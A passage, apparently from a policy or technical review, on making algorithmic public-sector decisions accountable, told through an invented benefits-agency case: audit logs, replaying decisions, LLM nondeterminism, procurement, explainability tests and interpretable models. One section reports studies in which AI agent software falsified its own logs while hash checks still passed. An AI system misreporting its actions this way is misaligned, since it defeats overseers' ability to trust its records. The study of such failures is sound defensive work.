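Engineers represent this kind of history as a provenance graph. In PROV, a standard from the web standards body W3C, the graph links data items, the activities that used or produced them, and the people or organisations responsible. For the flagged claim, an investigator would trace the flag back to the scoring run, then to the mismatch, the matching program and the December record. The agency can also follow the graph forwards from the matching program to list every other claim for which the program compared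 two different months, and so find people who never complained. *Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) argues for tracing both the inputs to a decision and its later effects across connected systems.

In practice the graph often has gaps. *The lifecycle of provenance metadata and its associated challenges and opportunities* (2016) describes provenance as naturally fragmented, because data pass through many systems run independently by different bodies. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) maps where provenance breaks off in the code of the social network's recommendation system. The benefits agency's graph would end at the employer's submission. If the employer had filed a wrong figure for the right month, the log would show the figure's source, but only the employer's payroll could show that it was wrong.

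### Running the decision again

A version registry stores every released model unchanged under its own identifier. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) lists details to record for each identifier, such as the code and training data versions, the test results and the name of whoever approved the release. For a language model, it also lists the standing instructions that accompany each request, the settings that control how varied the answers are, the documents the model can look up and the safety filters. Changing any of these can change the answers even if the model stays the same.

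An investigator who has the right model version and the stored inputs can replay the decision by running the model again and comparing the result with the logged output. For the benefits formula, a calculator is enough. A match shows that the logged model and inputs produce the logged output, but not that the inputs were correct. Replaying the March entry returns 0.5 again because the replay uses the same wrong figure.

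Replaying a language model is much harder, even when nobody has changed anything. An operator can turn off random selection so that the model always picks the most probable next piece of text, a setting called greedy decoding. The output can still vary because computers round numbers, and the rounded result of a sum can depend on how its terms are grouped. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The chips that run language models split long sums into parts, and the split can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives an example in which a tiny numerical difference makes the model output "butter" instead of "eggs", after which the rest of the text may also differ.

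The size of this effect depends on the number format. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested greedy decoding under 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and number of requests processed together. Accuracy scores varied substantially across these combinations with BF16, a 16-bit format, but hardly varied with FP32, a 32-bit format that needs twice the memory. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) reports a partial remedy with less overhead. It adds less than 4% delay and brings the outputs of different formats closer together, but does not guarantee identical text. Some specially written software produces identical outputs every time, but an agency that rents a model over the internet usually cannot choose what software the vendor's servers run.

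The vendor may also change the model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a cheap way to detect this, which is to request a single piece of text every hour and test whether the probabilities behind it have shifted. The study covered 189 access points from 10 providers over more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. 34 of them affected models whose weights are public, which users might expect to be more stable. Lambda and Nebius AI, two of the providers contacted, declined to share details. The paper estimates that the monitoring cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two alternatives, so a government customer has little excuse not to do something similar.

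Such changes can affect decisions about people. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked language models whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. A year later, the same request to an OpenAI model with the same dated identifier produced a different overall pattern of bias. For example, the extra money for founders from elite universities shrank by about a fifth. The evidence supports a change in the pattern as a whole, since no single difference passed the strictest statistical test. This was the only one of the four original models still available in the same way. Two had gone out of service, and the provider of the other had withdrawn it from the channel used for the audit. The 2025 responses carried no record of which model had served them, and Facchini recommends that providers attach a version record to every response.

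*Silent Updates* (2026) warns that, for the same reason, the model named in an agency's compliance documents may no longer be the one people are using. The agency can avoid this by running a model with public weights on its own servers and keeping a copy of each version, though it may then have to give up the strongest commercial models.

A replay can fail even for the simplest formula if the source data has been overwritten. Suppose the benefits agency repairs the matching program in 2027 and recalculates every mismatch. A replay from the live database in 2029 would then return a score of 0.27 and no flag. If the log kept only the output, the investigator would have a recorded score of 0.5 and no way to explain it. The log therefore has to hold a copy of each input, not just a pointer to a database field that will change. It should also hold the output, because for many language-model answers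 the stored text is the only version anyone will be able to examine. Brandes accepts a record that cannot support a replay, provided that this limitation and the reason for it are stated openly in the record.

### Showing that nobody changed the log

A log is weak evidence if the agency can quietly edit it before a hearing. An append-only log lets programs add entries but not alter or delete them. To detect anyone who gets around that restriction, engineers use a hash function, which turns any text into a short string that changes completely if a single character of the text changes. Each entry's hash covers the entry and the hash before it:

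hash of entry n = H(entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

If someone later changes 250 euros to 550 in the March entry, the entry no longer matches its hash, and recalculating the hash breaks the link to the next entry. An insider could recalculate every later hash as well, so the agency should regularly deposit the latest one with an outside body. Anyone can then check whether the old entries still produce the deposited hash.

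Checking a long chain one link at a time is slow, so large logs often use a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single root hash remains. Proving that the log contains a given entry then takes about one hash for each level of the tree. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which the proof for a log of 80 million events was 3 kilobytes.

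Ojewale and colleagues propose an audit trail for language models that uses such a chain and has three layers. The capture layer consists of small programs that send a record of each event, such as a training run, a change of settings or a request to the model, and a tool for managers to enter approvals and waivers with their names and reasons. The storage layer adds each record to an append-only file, along with the time, identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, and the hashes. The use layer lets an auditor verify the chain and retrieve specific records, such as everything that happened to one model in March.

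Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source library as a demonstration, with a sample log and a program that reports the first broken link in the chain. They did not measure its speed or storage needs, or test it with auditors in a working organisation. Their two scenarios, a mortgage chatbot and an assistant that drafts clinical notes, are hypothetical. The library also deposits nothing with an outside party, so anyone able to rewrite the file could rebuild the chain. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of protection for records: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. The library reaches the third level. Nian and colleagues measured a comparable mechanism and found that checking each action in advance and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

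A log with an intact hash chain can still contain false entries or leave events out. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on AI agents, which are language models that act by calling other programs. In 28 runs, the software running the agent was made to falsify its own log by leaving out a reply from the model or inventing a sentence. The log's hash chain verified every time. A second log, kept by a separate process outside that software, exposed all 28 falsifications. In a later test with rules fixed in advance, comparing the two logs caught 64 of 66 alterations. Careful reading is a poor substitute for this comparison. In another test, a human panel noticed 37% of altered records and wrongly suspected 10% of clean ones.

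*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves, under stated assumptions, that records written only by the audited party can never establish that it logged everything. The benefits agency can use its payments system as a second source if another department runs it. If that system shows 412 suspensions in March and the decision log shows 409, the log is missing three entries. Missing records do not prove misconduct. In one of Zhao's examples, an organisation loses an hour of logs while moving its storage, and the right conclusion is that nobody can tell whether the action in question had approval.

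### What a full log costs

The agency scores every claim, so a full log holds the incomes and changes of address of people it never flagged. Storing only a hash of each sensitive value can reduce this exposure, and the hash can later prove that a disclosed figure is genuine. *Mandato* (2026) proposes this to meet the GDPR's rule against collecting more data than necessary. However, an income figure has so few possible values that an attacker could find it by hashing them all, unless the system mixes in a secret random number. The 250 euros and the month it came from also can't be read back from a hash, so somebody still has to keep the originals for as long as a claimant can appeal.

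Encryption suits contested decisions better. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a log that encrypts the contents of each event and can disclose them one event at a time. Encryption also eases the conflict between an append-only log and a legal duty to delete personal data. When the retention period ends, the agency can destroy the key, which makes the contents unreadable but leaves the chain of hashes verifiable. Until then, it has to protect the keys as carefully as the data, because losing them early would destroy the evidence.

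Records of a simple score take up little space. A million entries a month at 2 kilobytes each come to 24 gigabytes a year. Logs of language models and agents are much larger, and keeping a second log to check them adds more. Dai and colleagues kept a second log that took up 2.78 times the space of the records it checked, although they put the necessary minimum at 1.08 times. Finding the relevant entry among millions may be harder than storing them all. Cobbe and colleagues warn that recording and disclosing everything can make a process harder to understand.

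Detailed logs also record how staff work. The entry for claim 48213 shows that the caseworker spent 40 seconds on it, which is useful to the claimant but uncomfortable for the caseworker. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 people who work with algorithmic systems, and 23 reported that employees had resisted or evaded record-keeping. One described colleagues who changed data in bulk to meet their targets and changed it back after the audit. Still, most respondents who had seen record-keeping change their organisation thought the change was positive. The respondents came from many sectors and volunteered through an online platform, so the figures are only a rough guide to public agencies.

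A more basic objection is that even a perfect log may not explain the reasoning behind a decision. Ojewale and colleagues concede that an audit trail establishes the order of events but not their causes. This limit applies to officials as much as to deep networks. The log records that the caseworker suspended the payment after 40 seconds, but not what the caseworker was thinking.

Adding a field for reasons helps only if somebody fills it in properly. Brandes tested a program that checks whether decision records follow a required format, and it accepted a record that left the rule, the limits and the route of challenge blank. Brandes also examined 25 real statements that online platforms had filed to justify removing or restricting content. Eighteen contained no free-text explanation of why the item fell under the rule.

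The objection is a weak argument against keeping a log, although it is right about what a log can prove. The claimant in the example could win on the wrong month alone, even if nobody understood the caseworker's thinking. Any later attempt to explain the score also depends on the log, because an expert in 2029 can analyse the model of March 2026 only if the agency kept that version and the inputs it received.

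## How a project builds the requirements in

An agency will have such a log, or explanations, only if somebody specifies them before the supplier builds the system. Several governments have published tools to help project teams do this. The AI technical standard from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency sets 148 criteria, 90 required and 58 recommended, that cover a system from design to retirement. Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment produces the impact level that determines a department's duties under the country's directive on automated decisions. In November 2023, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) released a Responsible AI Toolkit that takes project teams through questions about risk at each stage.

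For the invented benefits agency, the work could look like this:

| Stage | What the agency decides | What it writes down | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need and impact | Whether to use a model at all | Alternatives, likely harms, impact level | Whether the assessment still fits the finished system |
| Procurement | Supplier, access and disclosure rights | Contract | Supplier's demonstration on sample claims |
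| Data | Which records to use, for which months | Source and processing of each input | Whether values and dates match the source |
| Model | Points formula or network | Reasons for the choice, error rates | Accuracy on cases held back from training |
| Explanations | What each audience must be able to do | Draft letters and screens | Trials with claimants and caseworkers |
| Acceptance | Whether to accept the system | Results against the pass marks | Faithfulness, logging, replay |
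| Release | Which offices start, who can stop it | Approval and version identifier | Return to the previous version |
| Monitoring | Which results trigger a review | Error, override and appeal rates | Acceptance tests again, on live cases |
| Change | Whether an update is routine | Reason, approver, expected effect | Old and new versions on the same claims |
| Appeal | How to correct the case | Outcome and cause of the error | Whether similar claims need correcting |
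| Retirement | What to keep, and for how long | List of archived items | Whether an archived decision still replays |

### Need and impact

The Australian standard requires an agency to define the problem it wants to solve and assess alternatives that do not use AI. An obvious alternative for the benefits agency is a rule that flags any claim where the declared income differs from the employer's record for the same month by more than 150 euros. The rule might miss errors that the score would catch, but a caseworker could explain it in a sentence.

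Canadian government departments assess a system's impact with the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. (An earlier version had 51 and 34 questions.) The risk score as a percentage of 169 determines the impact level: up to 25% is level I, up to 50% level II, up to 75% level III, and anything higher level IV. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points can deduct 15% from its risk score.

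Suppose the benefits score gets 90 risk points, which is 53% of the maximum and puts it at level III. If the agency also gets 62 mitigation points, the risk score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and the system drops to level II, which has lighter duties in areas such as peer review and human involvement. Audit trails, system-produced reasons and a recourse process count towards mitigation, so an agency has a reason to plan them early.

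The model's opacity has little effect on the result. The section on the algorithm, which includes whether it can produce explanations for its outputs, carries at most 15 of the 169 points, compared with 55 for data and 52 for impact. Under the instructions, departments choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer, so a department that does not know whether a supplier's model can produce explanations gets a lower risk score than one that knows it cannot. Departments complete the assessment at the start of design and again before the system goes live, which gives them a chance to find out.

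The assessment score also depends on how a department describes its system. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning system that helps manage employment insurance workload show 30 risk points and level I, which required neither peer review nor notice. The benefits agency could likewise describe its system as a tool for ordering the caseworkers' queue. That would be accurate, but it would leave out that a caseworker suspended the payment on claim 48213 just 40 seconds after opening the flagged file.

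### Buying a system that the supplier keeps secret

An agency that buys a system depends on what the supplier will disclose. *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that buyers settle explanations and logging in the tender. It proposes turning each ethical principle into a requirement about how people interact with the system, and then into a contract clause. A clause can set a mandatory minimum, a criterion for comparing bids or a condition for accepting the finished product. For example, a mandatory clause might require that an official can override every recommendation and that the system logs both the recommendation and the final decision. Abbasi and colleagues derived the scheme from existing literature and did not study actual tenders, so there is no evidence yet that agencies using it get better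 explanations.

Buyers can also request standard documents. Australian assurance guidance suggests asking bidders for a model card, which briefly describes a model's purpose, limits, training data and performance. But Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) found in *Model Cards Revisited* that model cards are a poor source of information about explanations. They derived 43 documentation requirements from 26 AI guidelines, three documentation templates, three earlier studies and ten model cards. The earlier studies had highlighted five of these cards as good, and the other five came from popular models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform.

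None of the ten model cards contained information on explainability, although 21 of the 26 guidelines call for describing how a model produces explanations and for whom. The omission dates back to the original 2019 model card template, which has no item for explanations. None of the guidelines calls for reporting how developers tested the quality of explanations. Ten cards are a small sample, and they describe general models rather than finished government systems. Still, an agency that asks only for "a model card" will probably learn nothing about the model's explanations.

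Suppliers may also know the answers and withhold them. According to the Canadian tool, trade secrets can limit a department's ability to access and test a proprietary system. If the benefits score ran on the supplier's servers, the agency might be able to submit claims and receive scores without seeing the weights. It could still run some tests, such as lowering the mismatch on a flagged claim from 250 to 148 euros and resubmitting it to see whether the flag disappears. But it could not find out which past cases shaped the weights, or replay an old decision after the supplier had replaced the model.

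The agency has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract. The acquisition questions in the CDAO's *RAI Toolkit* cover documentation, usage rights, access to data in non-proprietary formats and access to audit the model. They also cover who is responsible when a purchased system goes wrong, and whether both sides have budgeted for audits, updates and eventual shutdown. One question is whether the system's output automatically includes an explanation. These questions are useful, but a team can answer "no" and carry on unless someone writes the requirement into the contract.

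Caputo adds the right to move to another supplier. He would require an agency to state what trade secrecy has kept out of its documentation and why, so that a court can judge the reason. In a lawsuit, the supplier could give the confidential material to the court and the challenger's experts under an order that restricts further disclosure. He argues that a system too secret for anyone to evaluate should not make decisions that affect people's rights.

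The benefits agency's contract could require the supplier to put a version identifier on every output and give 60 days' notice of any change. The supplier could deposit a copy of each version with an independent custodian, which would protect the supplier's secrets while preserving the evidence. The agency would also need permission to tell claimants which inputs the model used and how each affected the score.

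Some suppliers will charge more for such terms or not bid, and a small agency has little leverage over a large vendor. The Australian guidance also allows agencies to publish less about a system because of the risk of fraud or harm to commercial competitiveness. Those are reasons not to tell the public how the system works, but telling one claimant that the agency used an employer's record of 1,650 euros for December reveals very little.

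### Data and choice of model

The Australian standard requires only 9 of its 27 criteria on data. It only recommends mapping the points where data change form and mapping the data supply chain to ensure traceability. The error in claim 48213 arose at a point where data changed form, when the matching program compared April's declared income with December's wages. An agency could meet every required criterion without mapping that step, although the required data validation might still catch the error.

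Agencies must choose an algorithm suited to the system's purpose and the available data, but none of the 148 criteria includes a preference for an interpretable model. Comparing several trained models before choosing one is recommended, not required. That comparison is the natural point to include a short formula that adds up points as a baseline. Without this baseline, the agency will not know how much accuracy, if any, it gains by using an opaque model.

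### Making "must be explainable" testable

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 5*, the part of the standard on explainability, requires agencies to explain the system and its technology, including its capabilities and limits. Agencies "should" also explain its outputs to end users, but this is only a recommendation. For the benefits score, "end users" more naturally means caseworkers than claimants, so even the recommendation may not cover the people whose payments are at stake.

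Elsewhere the standard makes explainability testing mandatory, but only "as per the requirements". If an agency never required the system to explain individual outputs, the testers have no requirement to test those explanations against. The CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* is more helpful because it prompts teams to give every requirement an assessment method and benchmarks for success and failure.

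A sentence such as "the system must be explainable" has no benchmark. A supplier could satisfy it with a web page about machine learning. The benefits agency could replace it with requirements like these, whose numbers are illustrative:

| Who or what | Requirement | Time limit | Test and pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant | Find a wrong value or date in the letter and identify how to object | 10 minutes, without help | 100 people each read one letter, half of them with a planted error; at least 45 of 50 find it and at most 5 of 50 report an error in a correct letter |
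| Caseworker | Recognise a flag that rests on bad data | 5 minutes per claim | 200 claims, 40 with planted faults; staff catch at least 36 and reject at most 8 of the 160 sound flags |
| Explanation software | State a change in the inputs that really would remove the flag | Ready with the decision | 299 random flagged claims, rerun with the stated change; no failures |
| Auditor | Reproduce the logged score and trace each input to its source | One working day per claim | 59 random past decisions; no failures |

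The tests with people need a limit on false alarms as well as a target for finding errors. Otherwise, a letter that made every reader suspicious would pass. The planted errors should resemble real ones, such as a wage record from the wrong month, because an income of nine million euros would be too easy to spot.

The sample sizes in the last two rows come from the chance of seeing no failures in n random cases, which is 0.99^n if the true failure rate is 1%. That chance falls just below 5% at n = 299, so 299 successes in a row show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is under 1%. For a limit of 5%, 59 successes are enough. A supplier who demonstrates 50 perfect explanations has shown only that the failure rate is below about 6%.

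Tests with people are less precise. If 45 of 50 readers find the error, the true success rate could be from about 78% to 97%. Even at a true rate of 90%, about 200 of 2,000 people who receive a letter with a wrong figure will miss it. The agency has to decide whether that is acceptable, or whether caseworkers should also check the source records before suspending a payment.

The rerun test works for an opaque network as well as for the points formula, because it only requires submitting changed inputs. But it tests just one statement about the model, and a counterfactual can be true while the letter omits other factors that raised the score. If a language model writes the letters, Caputo would also require each explanation to cite specific evidence. The agency would then compare the citations with the file and test claims about the deciding factors against the system's behaviour in similar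 cases.

### Checking the reasons against the law

A letter can describe the model faithfully and still fail to give a legal reason for the decision. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026) built a program that checks for this fault in decisions on CalFresh, California's food assistance benefit. They used a language model to translate the state's eligibility rules and the county's stated reasons into logical conditions. A solver, which determines whether a set of conditions can all be true at once, then compared the reasons and the outcome with the rules.

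In one case, a county stopped a man's benefits because his income was too high for a one-person household. His monthly income was $2,678.41 and the limit the program applied was $2,082, so the solver found the reason consistent with the decision. When Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla changed the decision to "eligible" and kept the reason, the solver reported a contradiction and pointed to the income rule.

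They repeated this with 50 appeal cases, testing each in its original form and with the decision reversed. The program classified about 98% of the results correctly but was worse at naming the provision involved. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrongly named provisions and has a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.51 for income cases to 0.83 for citizenship cases.

The test was easy because every faulty example contradicted itself, like a letter that grants a benefit because the applicant earns too much. Most officials would notice such an error. The results therefore do not show how well the program would catch subtler faults, such as a missing exception or an outdated limit. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla also acknowledge that their logical rules cannot fully capture discretion and open-ended legal standards.

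The benefits agency could still use such a program to screen letters before they go out. It might stop a letter that ends a payment "because your risk score was high", since no eligibility rule mentions a risk score. But it would pass a letter that applied the right rule to December's wages instead of April's, because it doesn't check the facts.

### Release and monitoring

Australian agencies must release a system in phases and verify that it is ready, but a way to return to the last stable version is only recommended. The CDAO's deployment questions in the Pentagon toolkit include whether the system works on the hardware people will use and whether user training succeeded. The benefits agency could start with one office and have a second caseworker independently review every flag there for a month. Comparing the two caseworkers' decisions would show how often the first one missed a bad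 flag.

After release, the standard requires monitoring of explainability and of how people and the system work together, but it leaves the choice of measures to the agency. Caputo suggests tracking how often officials override a system and whether they approve its recommendations faster than anyone could check them. The 40-second suspension would stand out in that data. Appeals also provide evidence. If claimants keep winning because of wrong wage records that their letters did not mention, the letters are failing even if they passed their trial.

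### When an update needs new approval

An update can invalidate all of these tests. The Australian standard requires version control and some form of change management. *Statement 4* suggests recording who made each modification, under what authority and why. The standard only recommends regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests to see whether an update has broken something.

The Pentagon's push for speed leaves little time to repeat tests. Its January 2026 strategy calls for deploying the newest models within 30 days of public release and makes this a primary criterion for buying them (Department of War, 2026). Thirty days is enough to rerun an automated faithfulness test, but recruiting people for a new trial and retraining staff would be much harder to fit in.

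The strategy also leaves the status of the department's Responsible AI Toolkit uncertain. It directs the CDAO to align existing AI guidance with the new priorities and creates a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) points out that the strategy does not mention ethical AI use. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) describes how the CDAO's office, which owns the toolkit, stopped reporting directly to the deputy secretary and moved under the research and engineering chief in August 2025.

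The CDAO's *Responsible AI* page still presents the toolkit as the way to put the 2020 principles into practice. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* that the CDAO had workforce and collaboration problems in supporting responsible AI. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) summarised officials' accounts of projects that did not always follow the guidelines closely. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements to support Trump's 'truth-seeking'* (Harper, 2026) reported that new procurement guidance that month concerned other priorities, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The toolkit remains available, but a project manager under pressure to deploy has little reason to complete it.

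Caputo wants US administrative law to provide that reason. He proposes a "Model and System Dossier" for each AI system that an agency relies on to make rules or decide cases. The dossier would describe the system's role, data, performance, stress tests, monitoring, available explanations, changes, responsible officials and supplier restrictions, with more detail where the stakes are higher. Courts would review it as part of the record, so a claimant could challenge a decision by showing, for instance, that the agency had ignored a known fault. If the system had passed a proper independent audit, courts would presume that the technical side of the agency's decision was reasonable.

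The dossier would require the agency to document which explanations the system can produce and their known limitations, but it would not require the system to be explainable. The agency could comply by admitting that the explanations are poor. That is more honest than a made-up rationale, though it does not give the claimant a better explanation.

Under Caputo's proposal, an agency would also have to update the dossier, give public notice and explain the expected impact whenever it made a "material model change". Whether a change was material would depend on its effects on outcomes, on the factors that drive them, on particular groups and on the model's basic structure. Suppose the benefits agency refits its formula, and the weight on address changes rises from 0.5 to 0.7 while the weight on the income mismatch falls from 0.004 to 0.003. The share of claims flagged might stay the same. But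 a claimant with 10 months since the last report, three address changes and no mismatch would go from log-odds of −0.5 (a probability of 0.38) to 0.1 (a probability of 0.52). The agency would now flag that claim, although nothing about the claimant had changed. Caputo's test of which factors drive the output should detect this shift, which a check on the overall flag rate would miss.

An agency could avoid the trigger by making many small changes, each below the threshold. Comparing each new version with the last one that received public notice, instead of with the version just before it, would largely prevent this. A 2015 Supreme Court decision also poses a legal difficulty, because it barred courts from demanding public comment on changes to interpretive rules where the Administrative Procedure Act does not require it. Caputo replies that a material change amends the operative rule in practice,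 so the Act's existing process for amendments should apply. This argument is strongest when a model effectively decides cases. The benefits agency could answer that its score only selects claims for review and contains no rule.

Caputo's article blames procedure for slowing government down, and he raises the objection that his own proposal adds more of it. He answers that an agency can reuse one system audit across thousands of decisions and that automation should make auditing cheaper, so oversight costs could grow more slowly than the systems' complexity. He accepts that his proposal fails if audit costs rise in step with complexity. Nobody has tried the scheme yet, so the savings are a prediction. The cost argument is plausible for a score that stays in use for years, but much weaker for an agency that replaces its language model every few months.

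A good audit would also not settle an individual case. The benefits model could have a very low average error rate and a complete dossier and still flag claim 48213 because of the wrong month's wages. Caputo's presumption would cover the model's technical quality, so the claimant should still be able to dispute the wage figure, but would need the decision log to do it.

### Appeal and retirement

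None of the 148 Australian criteria mentions appeals by affected people, although the standard requires feedback mechanisms, human oversight and a process for handling incidents. Canada's directive requires that people have a way to challenge decisions, whatever the system's impact level. The benefits agency should settle the details of its appeals process during design, because they affect what it has to build. An appeals officer needs access to the decision log, the authority to correct a wrong input and a way to rerun the score.

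A successful appeal should also feed into change control. Besides correcting claim 48213, somebody has to repair the matching program and use the provenance records to find and notify everyone else the fault affected. Unless the contract covers the repair, a supplier that owns the matching program may charge extra for it.

All seven Australian criteria on retirement are required. Agencies must announce the shutdown, retain compliance records and securely decommission or repurpose the computing resources. That last step could destroy evidence, because "compliance records" does not clearly include the model's weights or the matching program. The claimant who contests the March 2026 decision in 2029 may be contesting the output of a system that no longer runs. The agency should therefore keep the weights, the matching program and the software needed to run them until the last appeal period ends.

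## What model comparisons show about choosing a simpler model

Even with complete records, an appeals officer can follow the benefits agency's formula but not a deep network. Agencies accept that drawback because they expect complex models to make fewer mistakes. Researchers test this expectation by fitting simple and complex models to the same past cases and comparing them on cases held back from training.

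### How interpretable models work

A points score adds and subtracts a few whole numbers. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives one for the risk of a new arrest within three years of leaving prison. It has five conditions about age and prior arrests. Four add a point each, and the fifth, being 40 or older, subtracts one. Someone released at 22 with three prior arrests, none of them for breaking a local ordinance, gets one point for age and one for having at least two arrests. The score uses the same conversion as the benefits agency, with log-odds equal to the points minus 1, so two points mean a risk of 73.1%.

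A rule list is a series of if-then statements, and the first one that applies determines the prediction. Rudin's example predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everybody else.

A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions, and each answer determines the next question. A tree with four levels asks at most four questions and has at most 16 end points. Larger trees quickly become unreadable. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) limited its trees to six levels because deeper trees typically have hundreds or thousands of branching points and end points.

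An additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

log-odds = constant + f₁(months) + f₂(address changes) + f₃(mismatch)

The benefits formula is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. In a more flexible model, the curve for months might stay flat for half a year and then rise steeply. Anyone can plot the curves and read off exactly how much each input added to one claimant's score. The best-known recent version is the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), from Microsoft Research, according to *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025). The EBM builds the curves from small decision trees, working through the inputs in turn.

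Finding a short model that is also accurate takes a lot of computation. Rudin describes the task as minimising this sum:

share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model

If λ is 0.01, the model gains another condition only if that condition lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible rule list would take too long, so CORELS, the program that produced Rudin's list, uses mathematical results to rule out most of them without checking them. It found the best list for her Florida data in under a minute. Older methods add one condition at a time and can end up with 200 when five would be enough, so a poor result from an old decision-tree program is weak evidence against interpretable models in general.

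### Rudin's argument and the COMPAS comparisons

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that high-stakes decisions should rest on interpretable models instead of black boxes with post-hoc explanations. She reasons that an explanation that matched a black box perfectly could replace it. An explanation that matches it 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and that person cannot tell that it is wrong.

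She also calls it a "myth" that interpretability necessarily reduces accuracy. Her claim is strongest for structured data with meaningful inputs, such as ages, dates and incomes. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the methods differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team could read the models, which helped them find and correct faults in the data, and this improved the predictions far more than changing methods did. This is one participant's account of one project, but the benefits agency's error was also in the data rather than the formula.

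Much of the debate has centred on COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* describes its 137 questions, including whether a defendant's parents ever went to jail, and its scores from 1 to 10. Rudin points out that more questions create more chances for typing errors. If staff mistype 1% of answers at random, about 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three answers.

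The evidence on accuracy came from records that the news organisation ProPublica collected on about 7,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) compared COMPAS with rule lists over ten splits of these data. The rule lists were right 66.5% of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0%, a difference much smaller than the variation between splits. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* recounts an earlier experiment in which 400 untrained online participants each judged 50 short descriptions of defendants. They averaged 62% accuracy, against 65% for COMPAS.

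These results give only limited support to Rudin's position. She acknowledges that experts designed COMPAS by hand and that it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. In ISO/IEC's terms, it is a closed box but not necessarily an opaque one. The comparison shows that secrecy and 137 questions did not make COMPAS's predictions more accurate, but it does not show that short rules can match the best machine learning. Readable rules also did not remove the racial disparity, since both the rule lists and COMPAS had much higher false positive rates for Black defendants than for white ones.

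*Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction* (Zeng, Ustun and Rudin, 2015) found that interpretable points scores were as accurate as the most powerful black-box models for many recidivism problems. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) compared interpretable and complex models by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random person who reoffended above a random person who did not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In Broward County, the AUCs of the best interpretable and best complex models differed by 0.003 to 0.017 for predictions over two years, and by up to 0.026 over six months.

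### Whether newer models have widened the gap

The usual alternatives to interpretable models are now boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees into one prediction. The main programs are CatBoost, LightGBM and XGBoost. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) found an average AUC across 40 datasets of 0.9188 for EBMs, 0.9174 for LightGBM and 0.9168 for XGBoost. More compact rule-based models scored lower than the leaders by about 0.006 to 0.014. Sixteen of the datasets were artificial, and the EBMs' lead was clearer on those.

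*TabArena* (2025), which ran 16 models on 51 real datasets, was less favourable to simple models. The best model for each dataset had, on average, 14.4% less error than an EBM and 30.6% less than a linear model, the type the benefits agency uses. For yes-or-no predictions, error here means 1 minus the AUC, so a 14.4% cut would raise an AUC of 0.80 to about 0.83. This is a strict comparison because the best model for each dataset was identified only after the results were in. Even RealMLP, the neural network that ranked first overall, left room for a 6.4% cut in error by the same measure.

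Pretrained tabular models, such as TabPFN and TabICL, have since outperformed conventional models on many datasets. Developers train them on a vast number of tables, many of them artificial. An agency then supplies its past cases and outcomes and a new case, and the model returns a prediction without further training. *Beyond IID* (2026) tested three such models against eight conventional ones on 142 datasets. At least one pretrained model was clearly best on half of the datasets and tied for best on another 20%. The pretrained models did worse on tables with more than 100,000 rows and on grouped data, where a model must make predictions for, say, a hospital missing from its training cases. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for a company that develops these models.

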